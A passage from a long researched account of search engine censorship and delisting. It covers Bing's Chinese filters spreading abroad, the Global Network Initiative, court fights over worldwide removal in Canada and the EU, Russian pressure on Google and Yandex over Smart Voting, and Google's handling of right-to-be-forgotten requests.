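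Four former Microsoft employees told Bloomberg that, over a period of eight years, they had separately raised concerns about Bing's growing blacklist. Managers answered that Microsoft had to obey Chinese law to do business in China. Critics inside Microsoft had less to expose than Dragonfly's critics at Google, who could leak an unannounced product, because Bing's censorship in China was already public knowledge.

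### When the Chinese filter reached other countries

On June 4, 2021, the anniversary of the Tiananmen Square massacre, people outside China searched Bing for "tank man", the unidentified protester who stood in front of a column of tanks in 1989. Hong Kong Free Press (2021) reported that the photograph of him was missing from both image and video searches. Bing displayed a message that there were no results, followed by "Check your spelling or try different keywords." This gave users in the United States and Europe a false explanation, whereas people using google.cn in China had at least learned that results were missing because of the law.

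Google still showed the photograph, which made the gap easy to spot. The Japan Times (2021) found the same problem on DuckDuckGo and other small search engines that license their results from Microsoft. After reporters contacted Microsoft, it blamed "an accidental human error", and pictures of the scene returned within hours. WTOP (2021) noted that Microsoft did not explain what the error was or how it happened. Three unnamed people later told Bloomberg that Microsoft had accidentally applied its Chinese blacklist worldwide.

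Six months later, Citizen Lab researchers found a less obvious case in the queries that Bing suggests as a user types, which they reported in *Bada Bing, Bada Boom* (2022). In December 2021, they tested nearly 105,000 names of people with well-read Wikipedia pages. They typed each name without its last letter, then in full, then with a space after it. They counted a name as censored if Bing never suggested it, even though Bing's data showed at least 35 searches for it in the country being tested over the previous six months.

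With Bing set to English and the United States, 32 names in Chinese characters met this test for censorship. Thirty of them belonged to people who are politically sensitive in China, mostly Communist Party leaders, compared with 11 in a random sample of 120 uncensored names. The probability of a gap that large arising by chance is less than one in a billion billion.

The result for names in the Latin alphabet was less clear at first. Most of the 641 censored names were related to pornography, and some, such as Dick Cheney's, were evidently caught by a filter for rude words. Only 11 were politically sensitive in China, including Xi Jinping, Tank Man and Li Wenliang, the doctor who warned colleagues about Covid-19, and that was too few to rule out chance. Bing might also have been bad at suggesting Chinese names in general. The researchers therefore compared Chinese names only with other Chinese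 names. All eight censored names were politically sensitive, compared with 18 of the 120 uncensored ones, a result that chance would produce about once in a million tries.

Microsoft replied on May 17, 2022, that it had found and corrected a misconfiguration. The next day, the researchers typed in all 366 dates of the year. In both the American version of Bing and the international version for China, "june fourth" was the only date that produced no suggestions. In the Canadian version, every date produced some. Vice quoted Microsoft's argument that suggestions largely follow what other users search for, so a missing suggestion does not prove that anyone blocked it. The company did not answer Vice's question about why Chinese political names in particular were missing for American users.

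### How a local filter can spread

A global search engine reuses software and data across countries, so a filter meant for one country can affect others in several ways. The simplest is that someone applies a list to the wrong set of countries, which is how Bloomberg's sources explained the missing "tank man" pictures. Other products that use the search engine can then reproduce the omissions. Citizen Lab found that suggestions were also missing from the search box of the Windows start menu, Microsoft's Edge browser and DuckDuckGo, so the filter affected people who had never visited Bing's website.

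Censorship can also spread across a border through shared data, without any such mistake. Bing bases its suggestions partly on past searches. If people in China search less for a forbidden name, because a filter discourages them or they are afraid, the name may appear unpopular in the data used to make suggestions in other countries. The researchers found some evidence of shared data. Of the 41 regional versions they compared, the American one gave suggestions most like those of the Chinese versions. But this mechanism cannot explain why Xi Jinping's name was missing in the United States, because people in China have no reason to avoid searching for their president.

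Many of Bing's developers work in China, and they may have thought the filtering was normal or been slower to notice when it spread. Microsoft might also have censored users abroad to please Beijing, but Citizen Lab found no direct evidence of this. The names missing in North America kept changing, which fits a fault in a complicated system better than a deliberate policy. Nobody outside Microsoft has established the cause of the 2022 case. Citizen Lab's firmest conclusion is that the filters could not have spread abroad if Microsoft had not built them for China.

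An earlier dispute shows how hard it is for outsiders to settle such cases. In February 2014, GreatFire accused Bing of censoring Chinese-language searches in the United States. eWeek's *Microsoft* (2014) reported the company's denial. GreatFire's *No error here* quotes Microsoft as saying that a fault had displayed a removal notice by mistake and that the results themselves were unaltered. Microsoft also blamed errors in 2021 and 2022. All three explanations may be true, but outsiders noticed the problem first in each case.

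### The Global Network Initiative

By then, Microsoft had made public promises about how it would handle government censorship. In October 2008, it co-founded the Global Network Initiative with Google, Yahoo, human rights groups, academics and investors. Congress was still considering the Global Online Freedom Act, and the companies preferred a voluntary code to a law.

Members promise to avoid or minimise the effect of government restrictions on their users' freedom of expression and privacy. Under the initiative's guidelines, a company should ask for censorship demands in writing, with the legal basis and the name of the responsible official. It should interpret these demands narrowly and challenge some of them. If it blocks something, it should tell users clearly that it has done so, why, and on whose authority.

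Bing follows part of this in China by telling users that it has removed results because of local law. Shaw told Bloomberg, in language similar to the guidelines, that Microsoft censors a result only in response to "a narrow legal order" and regularly pushes back. But a rule covering every query that contains 习 does not seem narrow. Bloomberg Law also reported that officials sometimes tell Microsoft's lawyers which topics are off limits, but that the company finds it more efficient to anticipate what they want. When it does so, officials make no demand that Microsoft could ask them to put in writing or could challenge.

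The initiative checks its members every two or three years. Each company picks an outside assessor from an approved list to examine its policies and a selection of real government demands. The company may withhold some material, such as legal advice and trade secrets. The assessor reports to the initiative's board, which includes companies, human rights groups, academics and investors. The board then votes on whether the company is making good-faith efforts to apply the principles and improving over time. The public sees only a summary, which usually disguises the details of individual cases. Microsoft passed in the rounds published in 2014, 2016 and 2020, while it was running Bing in China. The board judges effort and procedure, so readers can infer little from a pass about how much a company censors.

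The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, resigned from the initiative in October 2013. Edward Snowden's leaks had just revealed the scale of American surveillance, and secrecy orders barred companies from discussing their part in it. The foundation said it was no longer confident that member companies could speak freely about their own security, even within the group. Amnesty International had taken part in the founding talks but declined to join because it thought the principles too weak.

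Supporters answer that the confidential meetings let human rights groups influence decisions before a product launches. They cite Yahoo, which studied the risks of offering a Vietnamese service and decided to run it from Singapore, where Vietnamese police could not simply demand its data. That is an achievement that a public log of removals could not have produced, but such achievements depend on a company choosing to consult. Google belonged to the initiative throughout its work on Dragonfly, and the public still learned of the project from a leak.

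Legislators have had no more success with Bing. In March 2024, after Bloomberg's investigation, Senator Mark Warner urged Microsoft to consider withdrawing it from China (Gallagher, 2024, *US Senator urges Microsoft to withdraw Bing from China*). Microsoft had already argued in the investigation that leaving would only cut people off from information.

Several members of the initiative now build AI assistants. Google and Microsoft helped found it, Meta joined in 2013 as Facebook, and all three were still members in 2024. Membership is voluntary, so the promises do not bind AI developers that stay out. The initiative can do no more than expel a member that breaks them.

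## Removing results in one country and not in others

Outside China, search companies usually respond to a government's removal demand with regional delisting, which hides the link only from users in that country. This compromise satisfies the government within its own territory and leaves results elsewhere unchanged. It is also easy to implement, because a search engine needs only a list of web addresses and the countries in which to hide each one, whereas national versions of an assistant need separate instructions, filters or weights.

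Companies seldom fight such demands. American law protects them from most lawsuits over other people's content. In other countries, they may be liable once somebody tells them that a page is unlawful, explains Wendy Seltzer, the lawyer who founded the archive that became Lumen.

### The test of 2002

In 2002, Google was already removing sites from its results in some countries and not in others, without telling its users. For *Localized Google search result exclusions*, Harvard researchers Zittrain and Edelman compared google.com with the German and French versions, google.de and google.fr, between October 4 and 21 of that year. They started from a list of several thousand sites likely to be controversial, most of them because of white supremacist content.

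For each site, they searched all three versions of Google for pages that did not contain the string "asdfasdf". Google required a search term, and because hardly any page contains that string, excluding it returned practically the whole site. They could then compare the number of pages each version reported. If google.com reported many pages and google.fr reported none, Google was evidently hiding the site in France.

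Researchers found 113 sites wholly or partly missing from google.fr. Of these, 65 were also missing from google.de, and no site was missing only in Germany. Google's Swiss version seemed to match the French one. These figures are a minimum, because the researchers could find only the exclusions they thought to look for.

All three versions drew on the same index of about 2.5 billion pages, so Google was probably removing links as it served the results. For example, a search for Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, returned the forum's own pages as the first three results on google.com, and google.de left them out. The filter was crude. It missed some addresses that included a port number, which specifies the channel a browser uses on a server, and Google still offered its stored copies of the excluded sites. Seth Finkelstein, who helped with the study, pointed out that some of the excluded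 addresses might have changed hands, in which case Google was hiding a new owner's pages because of what the old owner had published.

According to *Google Filters Sites in France and Germany*, a news report on the study, Google said it removed sites that might conflict with local law but would not say how many. Edelman told CBS News that users would not know about the removals unless they compared results side by side, and suggested putting a placeholder where a link had been. Google had adopted something similar in France and Germany by the time it opened google.cn in 2006.

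Other researchers soon automated such comparisons. *Web site shows search censorship in different countries* (2006) describes a tool at Indiana University that let anyone compare the American, Chinese, German and French versions of Google or Yahoo. It displayed the words that were common in one country's results but rare in another's. The tool did not need the companies' cooperation, and a government could not stop the comparison by ordering removals in its own country. The tool could not have detected results that were removed worldwide, because every version would have lacked them.

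### From web addresses to the user's location

In 2002, Google normally sent people in France to google.fr, but anyone who knew that results had been removed there could easily switch to google.com to find them. Regional delisting therefore did little to hinder curious users, which made it unsatisfactory to a judge who wanted an order obeyed.

Google closed this gap in October 2017, when it began choosing results by the user's apparent location, whichever Google address they type. It judges location partly from the IP address, a number that identifies an internet connection and roughly indicates where it is. Someone in Paris who types google.com now gets the results for France. To see another country's results, they have to change their settings or use a virtual private network (VPN), which routes the connection through a server abroad.

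The change made national removals harder to evade. Google cited this in court to argue that worldwide removals were unnecessary, which helped keep results available abroad. The change also made removals harder for outsiders to measure, because researchers can no longer rely on opening two national versions from one place and need a connection in each country.

### A Canadian order for the whole world

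Google made that argument in Canada, where courts had already ordered it to remove results everywhere. Equustek, a small company in British Columbia, made devices that let industrial machines from different manufacturers communicate. It accused Datalink, one of its distributors, of relabelling Equustek's product and later using Equustek's trade secrets to build a rival one. Datalink disobeyed several court orders, left the province and kept selling from an unknown location through a changing set of websites.

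Google's search results were sending customers to Datalink, though nobody accused Google of wrongdoing. Google voluntarily removed 345 pages from google.ca only, but Datalink moved the material to new pages on the same sites. In June 2014, a judge in British Columbia ordered Google to remove the whole sites from its results worldwide until the end of the trial.

In *Google Inc. v. Equustek Solutions Inc* (2017), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the worldwide removal order by seven votes to two. Justice Rosalie Abella wrote for the majority that most of Datalink's sales took place outside Canada, so removing its sites only from Canadian results would not have prevented most of the harm. Canadians could also have found the sites through foreign versions of Google. Google did not claim that a worldwide removal would cost it much, and it already removed child sexual abuse material and hate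 speech from its results.

Google objected that a global order might conflict with other countries' laws. Abella called this theoretical and said that if the order did require Google to break a foreign law, Google could bring evidence to the British Columbia court and ask it to change the order. She did not accept that the case was about speech, since the Supreme Court had never held that freedom of expression requires anyone to assist unlawful sales.

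The two dissenting judges thought the temporary order was permanent in practice, because Equustek had obtained more than it had asked for and had little reason left to go to trial. They also objected that the order bound a company that was not a party to the dispute.

Less than a month later, Google sued Equustek in California to have the order declared unenforceable in the United States. In *Google LLC v. Equustek Solutions Inc* (2017), the US District Court for the Northern District of California sided with Google under Section 230, a law that prevents online services from being treated as the publishers of what other people post. Judge Edward Davila reasoned that punishing Google for failing to remove Datalink's pages would treat it as their publisher. He warned that such orders threaten "free speech on the global internet" but did not decide whether this one violated the First Amendment's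 guarantee of free speech. The ruling is a weak precedent because it left that question open and because Equustek did not defend itself.

Google took its American ruling back to the Supreme Court of British Columbia and asked it to lift the order. The court refused in *Equustek Solutions Inc. v. Jack* (2018). Justice Smith pointed out that no American law prohibited Google from hiding Datalink's sites. The American ruling meant only that nobody could use American courts to make Google hide them. He also noted that Google had changed its position, because it had earlier given the Canadian court no reason to think the order would violate Californian law.

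The American court had protected Google from enforcement in the United States, but the Canadian order was still binding in Canada, where Google did business. That order still required Google to hide the sites from Americans.

Google also argued that the removals had failed because Datalink was still selling. Smith answered that Datalink was unlikely to keep creating new websites if the removals did not hurt it. By late 2017, the court had issued nine supplementary orders to cover the new sites. This is reasonable evidence that delisting was a nuisance to Datalink, but it does not show how many sales Equustek recovered.

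### A European limit with an exception

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, also wanted the right to be forgotten, which covers searches for a person's name, to apply worldwide. In May 2015, it ordered Google to apply every successful removal request to all versions of its search engine. Google removed the links only from its versions for EU countries. It later offered to hide them from anyone searching from the applicant's country, whichever version they used. The CNIL considered this inadequate and fined Google €100,000 in March 2016.

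Google challenged the fine before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, which asked the Court of Justice of the EU how far the right extended. In *Google v CNIL* (2019), the Court of Justice accepted much of the CNIL's reasoning. It agreed that a link seen outside the EU can harm someone inside it, and that only worldwide delisting would protect that person fully. It also held that EU legislators had the power to require worldwide delisting.

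EU lawmakers had not required search engines to remove links worldwide. The court observed that many countries do not recognise a right to have links removed, and that countries balance privacy against the public's freedom of information differently. EU law also gave regulators no procedure for weighing the interests of people outside the EU. Google therefore had to remove the links in all member states, but not elsewhere. Where necessary, it also had to take measures that would at least "seriously discourage" people in the EU from finding the links through another version of its search engine.

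Near the end of the judgment, the court added that EU law does not forbid worldwide delisting, even though it does not require it. A national authority or court may still order it after weighing privacy against freedom of information by its own country's standards. *Google v. CNIL*, a commentary in the journal *European Papers*, argues that this gives some legitimacy to a global version of the right. Google won the case when the Conseil d'État annulled the fine in March 2020, but another European authority could still order worldwide delisting.

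### Whose law applies to everyone

The case for worldwide removal is strong when much of the harm occurs abroad. Filtering results by location makes it harder for Canadians to find Datalink, but buyers in Texas can still find it without having to evade anything. For this reason, Smith called Google's new system "at best, a partial answer". People who want to hide an old conviction from a foreign employer have the same problem.

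Evasion within the country matters less than it once did. Someone who searches for a new neighbour's name out of curiosity is unlikely to set up a VPN to check for missing results, but a journalist investigating that neighbour may well do so. Delisting by the searcher's location therefore hides results from casual searchers much better than from determined ones, which is probably enough for most privacy complaints.

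The argument against worldwide removal is that if every government with power over a search company could order it, the search engine would show only what none of them had banned. Suppose fifty countries each order the removal of 1,000 different pages. With regional delisting, a user in any of those countries loses 1,000 pages. With worldwide removal, every user loses 50,000, at least 49,000 of them on the orders of other countries.

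Abella answered that courts can judge each order separately and avoid those that would offend another country's core values. But the court that issues the order also decides whether it is offensive abroad, and the company has to provide the evidence. This may work in British Columbia, where Google could argue its case at length and appeal twice, but it would offer little protection where courts do what their government wants.

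Distinguishing orders about property from orders about speech does not help much either. Four years after the Canadian decision in Equustek, a Moscow court ordered Google and its Russian competitor Yandex to stop showing results for an opposition campaign, and it also acted to protect a company's intellectual property. That order concerned users in Russia. If it had applied worldwide, the reasoning in Equustek would have required a foreign court to look beyond the trademark claim and recognize that the case was political.

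Goldman (2017), in *US Court Protects Google From Canadian Court's Delisting Order*, concluded that the best outcome still attainable was a search index that differed from country to country. He did not celebrate this, since it means there is no longer one internet. Still, it limits the damage any one government can do to people in other countries. Each government keeps its power over the people, offices and bank accounts on its own territory.

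### Russia's list and Google's partial obedience

Google and Microsoft often had to guess what China wanted them to remove, but Russia gave search engines a list. A Russian law that took effect in November 2017, better known for restricting VPNs, prohibits search engines from showing links to websites that the state has blocked. They are supposed to connect to a database run by Roskomnadzor, the communications regulator, and filter out the sites it lists.

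Google did not connect to the database, and a Russian court fined it 500,000 roubles, about $7,500, in December 2018. Two months later, the Russian newspaper *Vedomosti* reported that Google was receiving the list from the regulator, checking the entries itself and removing about 70% of them. Further fines followed for the links it left up, rising to 3 million roubles, about $40,000, in December 2020. The fines were trivial for Google, so if pressure made it cooperate, the risk that Russia would block its services is a likelier reason.

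*A story of (non)compliance, bias, and conspiracies* (Makhortykh, Urman and Wijermars, 2022) used Google's own figures to show that Russian requests to remove search results had grown particularly quickly since the second half of 2020. Across all its services, Google received more removal requests from Russia than from any other country, and it was granting a growing share of them. It complied with about 40% of Turkey's requests and almost none of China's. The growing share for Russia may mean that Google had become more willing to comply, or that more of the content Russia wanted removed was clearly illegal. More than 90% of the Russian requests concerned copyright, and outsiders could not tell how many of those were political.

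### The voting campaign of 2021

The parliamentary election of September 17–19, 2021 put much greater pressure on Google. Allies of the jailed opposition leader Alexei Navalny ran a project called Smart Voting to keep opposition voters from splitting their votes. It told people in each district which candidate had the best chance of beating the ruling party's candidate. Research on the 2019 local elections in Saint Petersburg suggested that the project worked.

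On September 3, a Moscow commercial court prohibited Google and Yandex from using the words "Smart Voting" as a search keyword. A wool company that had registered the name as a trademark in July brought the case. Meduza's *We know this stuff is complicated but* (2021) says the company acquired the rights in mysterious circumstances, and that Roskomnadzor ordered Apple, Google and two network companies to stop providing services that helped Smart Voting get around blocking. On September 7, Russia blocked Smart Voting's website. Yandex announced the same day that it had removed the site from its results to comply with the ban, according to Al Arabiya's *Russian search engine delists Navalny’s tactical voting site after ban* (2021).

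Makhortykh and colleagues had software imitate a person browsing and collect the first ten results for "Smart Voting" in Russian from both search engines between September 10 and 20. Neither obeyed the court literally, since both kept showing results for the phrase. Yandex had said it was unclear what the court wanted it to do. The two sets of results were very different, however:

| Results for "Smart Voting" | Google | Yandex |
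| --- | --- | --- |
| Links to the campaign's own pages | Throughout the period | One, on one day |
| Links to blogs | A few | 20% to 40% of top links |
| Neutral pages | About half | About half |
| Other pages | Nearly all favourable | More hostile than favourable |

Many of the blogs on Yandex were anonymous and favoured the Kremlin, and some results repeated officials' claims that Smart Voting was a Pentagon project. Makhortykh and colleagues regard this as political bias, but their comparison cannot show whether anyone at Yandex adjusted the ranking. Delisting could explain part of the difference. If a search engine removes a campaign's own pages from the top ten, other pages move up, and in Russia many of the available pages were hostile. A user would still see a full page of results.

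Google's results were much better for voters. The researchers think Google disobeyed the order mainly because it was impractical, since search engines are built to remove particular sites, not to return nothing for a phrase. That explains why Google still returned results for the query, but not why it kept linking to the blocked website, which it could have removed as easily as Yandex did.

On September 17, the first day of voting, Google gave way to Russian pressure and removed the Smart Voting app from its Russian app store, as did Apple. *The New York Times* reported that the Russian authorities had threatened to prosecute Google's local staff and had named particular employees. In March 2022, *The Washington Post* reported that agents of the FSB, Russia's security service, had come to the Moscow home of Google's most senior executive in the country and given her 24 hours to have the app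 removed or go to prison. According to the *Post*, Google moved her to a hotel under an assumed name, but the agents came to her room and told her she was still running out of time, and the app was gone within hours.

Officials also targeted the campaign's other channels. Supporters had published the list of recommended candidates on Google Docs. JAMnews' *Elections in Russia* reports that large internet providers began blocking the entire service on the night of September 16, although businesses and schools across Russia relied on it.

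Google removed the app but kept the search links up through the election, defying the trademark order. Its compliance therefore depended on which service the state was pressing. The threats that made Google yield reportedly concerned the app, and there is no sign that the FSB made the same threat over search results.

### What happened after Google lost its Russian office

A law passed in July 2021 required foreign internet companies with more than 500,000 daily users in Russia to open an office there. Critics saw the requirement as a way to ensure that there would always be employees to threaten. Google already had an office, and in December 2021 a Moscow court fined it 7.2 billion roubles, about $98 million, for repeatedly failing to delete banned content. The court calculated the fine as a share of Google's annual revenue in Russia, which made it thousands of times larger than earlier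 fines.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the authorities seized the bank account of Google's Russian subsidiary. Google announced in May that the subsidiary could no longer pay its staff or suppliers and would file for bankruptcy, but that Google's free services, including search, would remain available in Russia. A court imposed another fine of 21 billion roubles in July, and a Moscow court declared the subsidiary bankrupt in October 2023.

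The seizure removed much of the Russian state's leverage over Google. The government could no longer threaten a local executive or take money from a working business, although it could still slow down or block Google's services. Google was back in roughly the position it had held in China before 2006, serving users from abroad as long as the government allowed it.

Yandex had no such option, because its staff, servers and most of its customers were in Russia. Its Dutch parent completed the sale of the Russian business, including the search engine, to a group of Russian investors in July 2024. The Russian state had once tried and failed to build its own search engine, but it had little need for one with Yandex following the blacklist.

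Russia has since extended its controls from search engines to the people who use them. A law in force since September 1, 2025 sets a fine of 3,000 to 5,000 roubles (roughly $40 to $60) for deliberately searching for material on the state's list of extremist works, including through a VPN. The list has more than 5,000 entries. Searching for this material could be risky even if a foreign search engine refused to hide it. Fear of the law can also stop people from searching at all, which researchers can't detect by looking for links missing from the results.

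The European and American rulings gave Google legal grounds to keep showing a page in other countries after one country had banned it. Neither ruling restored the page for users in the country that ordered the removal, because the judges did not question a state's power to control search results on its own territory. Google's executive in Moscow would have been just as vulnerable even if every court outside Russia had ruled in the company's favour.

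## The right to be forgotten in European search results

In Europe, private individuals can also make a search engine hide a lawful page. Anyone whose name brings up an old, embarrassing story can ask the search company to delist it, and the company makes the first decision. A regulator or a judge usually gets involved only if the company refuses.

### The debt notices of 1998

In 1998, the Spanish newspaper *La Vanguardia* printed two notices about a forced sale of property to recover social security debts. One concerned Mario Costeja González. The newspaper later put the notices online, and they came up when people googled his name. In 2009, he asked the newspaper to take them down because the matter was long over. The newspaper refused, saying it had published them lawfully, according to the summary of *Google Spain SL, Google Inc. v. Agencia Española de Protección de Datos* in Inimõigustegiid,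 an Estonian guide to human rights law.

Costeja then went to Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD. According to Digital Watch's *Google Spain SL and Google Inc. v. Agencia Española*, the authority rejected his complaint about the web page but upheld the one about Google's links to it. Google sued, and the Spanish court asked the Court of Justice of the EU how to interpret European data protection law.

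That law places duties on the "controller", meaning whoever decides why and how to process personal data. Google argued that it was not a controller, because its software treats all web pages alike and does not pick out personal data. The Court of Justice disagreed in *Google Spain SL v Agencia Española de Protección de Datos (AEPD)* (2014). The judges reasoned that Google collects, indexes, stores and ranks pages for its own purposes, and that this is a separate activity from the newspaper's. They were most concerned about searches for a name, which gather scattered facts into a profile that would otherwise be very hard for a stranger to put together. Spanish law applied to the American company because it had an office in Spain that sold the advertising shown beside the results.

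*La Vanguardia* could keep its page because publishing a page and linking to it in search results are separate activities. A ministry had ordered the auction notices published to attract bidders, and newspapers can invoke legal protections for journalism that search engines cannot. A page can therefore be lawful even when listing it in results for a person's name is not, and the person can ask the search engine to remove the link without first approaching the publisher.

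Under the ruling, people can have a result removed if the information is inadequate, irrelevant, no longer relevant or excessive. They do not have to prove that the result harms them. As a rule, their privacy outweighs both the company's commercial interest and the public's interest in finding the page by searching for their name. The main exception is people who play a role in public life.

### One request, from the web form to the courts

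Suppose a baker in Lyon wants to remove a 2009 article about her bankruptcy from searches for her name. On Google's web form, she proves her identity, lists the article's address and the search that leads to it, and explains briefly how the article relates to her. Bertram, Bursztein and colleagues (2019), in *Five Years of the Right to be Forgotten*, describe what happens next. They all worked for Google, and they had access to records that outsiders have never seen. At least one employee reviews each request by hand and considers four things:

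- whether the request is valid, which requires exact web addresses and a connection to a European country
- who is asking, because the public has more interest in a politician than in a private person, and because some applicants are children or impostors
- what the page contains, such as a violent crime, a medical condition or business dealings that matter to customers
- who published it, because a government that puts a record online may have decided that the public should know

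If Google agrees, it removes the article from its European results for the baker's name. People can still find it by searching for "Lyon bakery bankruptcy". If Google refuses, it emails her a short explanation, and she can then complain to the CNIL or go to court. The CNIL can order Google to remove the link, and Google can challenge that order in the French courts, as it did when the CNIL ordered worldwide delisting.

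Google took a median of 85 days to decide on a request in the first two months, while its reviewers worked out what the new standard meant, and a median of six days from 2017. Some decisions were easy. Google removed from its results an interview with a child who had survived a terrorist attack, and it kept an article about a businessman who received a long prison sentence for attempting fraud while in a senior position at a major company. Others were harder. One applicant asked Google to remove an article about their acquittal for domestic violence. The article reported that the court acquitted them because nobody had shown the judge a medical report confirming the victim's injuries. Google removed it because of the acquittal, though a future partner might well have wanted to read it.

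Regulators have overruled Google's refusals to remove search results. In 2017, the Swedish data protection authority, now called IMY, ordered Google to remove several such results. IMY later found that Google had interpreted one of these orders too narrowly and taken too long to carry out another. In the court case that followed, judges in Stockholm held that Google could not disregard information just because an applicant had not entered every web address in its form, as Edvardsen reports in *Swedish court rejects Google's appeal in RTBF case*. The ruling could matter to many applicants. Bertram and colleagues found that Google had rejected 25.8% of requests since 2016 because of the applicant's own errors, such as giving an incomplete web address.

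### When the person says the result is false

Costeja never disputed that the notices were true. Cases are harder when the applicant says a page is false, because Google did not write the page and has no reporters to check it. Two people in Germany, known in court as TU and RE, asked Google to delist articles that criticised the investment model of a group of companies they were involved in, and to remove thumbnail photographs of themselves from its image search. Google refused, saying it did not know whether the articles were accurate, according to The Star's *Google must remove 'manifestly inaccurate' data, EU top court says* (2022). The lower German courts sided with Google, but the country's highest civil court referred the case to the Court of Justice.

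In *TU and RE v Google LLC* (2022), the Court of Justice ruled that a person who asks Google to remove a link because the information is false must show that it is "manifestly inaccurate", at least in a part that matters to the article as a whole. The applicant needs only the evidence a person could reasonably be expected to find, and does not need a court judgment against the publisher. Google must remove the link if the evidence is sufficient, but it does not have to investigate. If the evidence is insufficient, Google may keep the link, and the applicant can turn to a regulator or a court. Google must also assess a thumbnail separately from the article it illustrates, because search results show the picture without the article.

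The ruling spares search companies from having to settle every factual dispute, and protects publishers from people who merely assert that an article is wrong. It still allows Google to conclude that an article is false without hearing from the journalist who wrote it. To protect readers, the judges also required Google to put a warning in the search results if it learns of a pending legal case about an article's accuracy. Unlike delisting, the warning gives users more information rather than less. *Erasure requests* (2022), on the English barristers' blog Panopticon, notes that the publisher eventually took the articles down, so TU and RE got most of what they wanted anyway.

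### Who asks, and for what

By February 16, 2025, Google had received 1,728,375 requests to remove 6,809,234 web addresses from its search results, according to its *Requests to delist content under European privacy law*. It had finished reviewing about 5.9 million of these addresses and removed 51.3% of those it had reviewed. People asked Google to remove about 814,000 addresses in 2024, more than in any earlier calendar year.

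Google has also become more willing to remove links, or the requests have become better. Bertram and colleagues found that Google removed 44.5% of the links it was asked to remove in the first five years. Subtracting their figures from Google's later totals gives a rate of roughly 60% since mid-2019. One possible reason is that people now complain about different sites. Four of the ten sites that have lost the most links are Swedish, including mrkoll.se, a service for looking people up, and Google grants most requests about them. None of the four was among the top twenty in 2019. But they account for only about 116,000 of the three million removed links, so they cannot explain much of the increase.

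From January 2016, Google's reviewers labelled each request by type of applicant. Bertram and colleagues counted the results up to May 2019:

| Applicant | Share of addresses requested | Share of those removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private individuals | 84.3% | 46.5% |
| Minors | 5.6% | 77.2% |
| Public figures outside government | 4.0% | 37.7% |
| Officials and politicians | 3.5% | 13.2% |
| Companies | 2.2% | 0% |
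| People acting for someone who has died | 0.4% | 24.3% |

News sites made up 18.5% of the web addresses that people asked Google to remove, directories of people and businesses 16%, social media 13.1% and government pages 2.4%. Google removed more than half of the directory and social media links but only 34.5% of the news links and 19.1% of the government ones. About 17% of all removals concerned the applicant's legal history, including crimes and professional wrongdoing.

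The pages people want to hide depend partly on what their country publishes. A third of Italian requests and a quarter of British ones were about news sites, compared with about a tenth in Germany, where newspapers tend not to name people in crime stories. In Spain, 10.4% of the requested addresses were on government sites, because Spanish law requires the state to publish notices and pardons that name individuals. Costeja's notices were an early example of this problem.

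Three quarters of applicants listed five addresses or fewer. The thousand busiest applicants, mostly law firms and reputation management agencies, submitted 16.3% of the addresses and obtained 23.4% of the removals. This implies a success rate of about 64% for them and 41% for everyone else. They may choose stronger cases or make fewer mistakes on the form. Either way, people who can pay for help seem more likely to get addresses removed.

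### How outsiders obtained these figures

Google's first transparency reports on the right gave totals and the most affected sites, but little information about what people wanted removed or why. In 2015, *The Guardian* found more detailed data on 218,320 requests that Google had accidentally left in the source code of the report's web page, according to The Verge's *A new look at the people erasing themselves from Google Search*. Google had classified 95% of the cases as requests to remove private information, according to TechYes' *Google transparency report right to be forgotten 2015* (2015).

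The leaked figure makes the right look more harmless than the later research does, but the two are hard to compare. The 2015 figure counts requests, whereas Bertram and colleagues counted web addresses. From 2016, reviewers also had separate categories for crime, professional wrongdoing, professional information and politics, and some of what they put there may previously have counted as private information.

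Eighty academics had meanwhile published an open letter asking for more data about what search engines remove and who requests the removals. Google's reviewers began using the new labels in January 2016, and Google added the results to its public report two years later. The leak and the letter probably sped this up, though Google has never said so.

Outsiders still have to rely on Google for all of this information. Bertram and colleagues could not release even a sample of addresses with their labels, because the addresses would reveal the applicants. They put half of the addresses in a miscellaneous category. Google also had to correct its totals in December 2019, when it announced that it had counted 65,063 addresses too many, an error that nobody outside the company could have caught (Google, *Search removals under European privacy law visible changes*).

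### The people missing from the decision

When a Google employee reviews a delisting request, only the applicant has presented a case. The publisher does not know about the request, and nobody represents the people who might search for the name, so the reviewer has to imagine what they would say.

A businessman convicted of benefit fraud got Google to delist 150 links by sending it forged documents that said a court had acquitted him. Google discovered the forgery only because he later asked it to delist reports of another conviction, this time for forging court documents about his acquittal. Reviewers then re-examined what he had sent and restored all 150 links. The newspapers that had covered his trials could presumably have exposed him at once.

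The right to appeal is just as lopsided. An applicant whom Google wrongly refuses can complain, but when Google wrongly grants a request, hardly anyone finds out except the applicant, who has no reason to object. Regulators can also fine a search company for removing too little, while no comparable penalty exists for removing too much. This is the imbalance that Wu described. Yet Google refuses to remove almost half of the addresses it reviews, and nearly seven in eight of those submitted by officials and politicians. Pressure on an intermediary evidently does not always lead to wholesale removal, at least when the company is rich enough to employ reviewers and the law allows it to refuse.

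The notice that Google shows to users does little to show which searches have had results removed. MarTech's *Thanks To “Right To Be Forgotten,” Google Now Censors The Press* points out that it also appeared in searches for names from which Google had removed nothing. Yahoo China's notice in 2006 had the same defect, but Google had a better reason for it. If the notice appeared only after a real removal, an employer who searched for a job applicant's name could infer that the applicant had something to hide.

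Publishers can also hide articles from search engines outside this procedure. On one popular Italian news site, about 20% of the addresses that people had asked Google to delist were also on the site's own list of pages that search engines should not crawl. Google had decided to keep some of these articles in its results in the public interest. The site's reasons for blocking them are unknown, but the blocked articles no longer appear in any search engine, even in searches that don't include the person's name.

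Defenders of the right have a good answer to much of this criticism. Most applicants are private individuals, and many want to hide a home address, an old profile or a photograph. A delisted article stays online, and anyone who searches for the event can still read it. Regulators and courts can reverse Google's refusals, so a private company does not have the final say. The public seems to have lost little, if anything, in one typical case, where Google removed three links to a Spanish government page summoning someone to city hall over a tax debt.

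This answer is strongest for directories and social media and weakest for crime reporting, where a name is often what a reader would search for. The right of appeal is also of limited use, because it can correct only refusals and, in Britain, such disputes seldom reach the courts. Panopticon suggests that uncertainty about the outcome is a major reason they don't.

### The dispute over telling publishers

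For almost ten years, Google partly made up for publishers' absence from delisting decisions by notifying them afterwards. In July 2014, it began sending website owners the addresses of pages it had delisted, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Webmaster Tools Now Notifying Webmasters Of Right To Be Forgotten Removals* (2014) reported. A newspaper that disagreed could write about the removal or ask Google to reconsider it.

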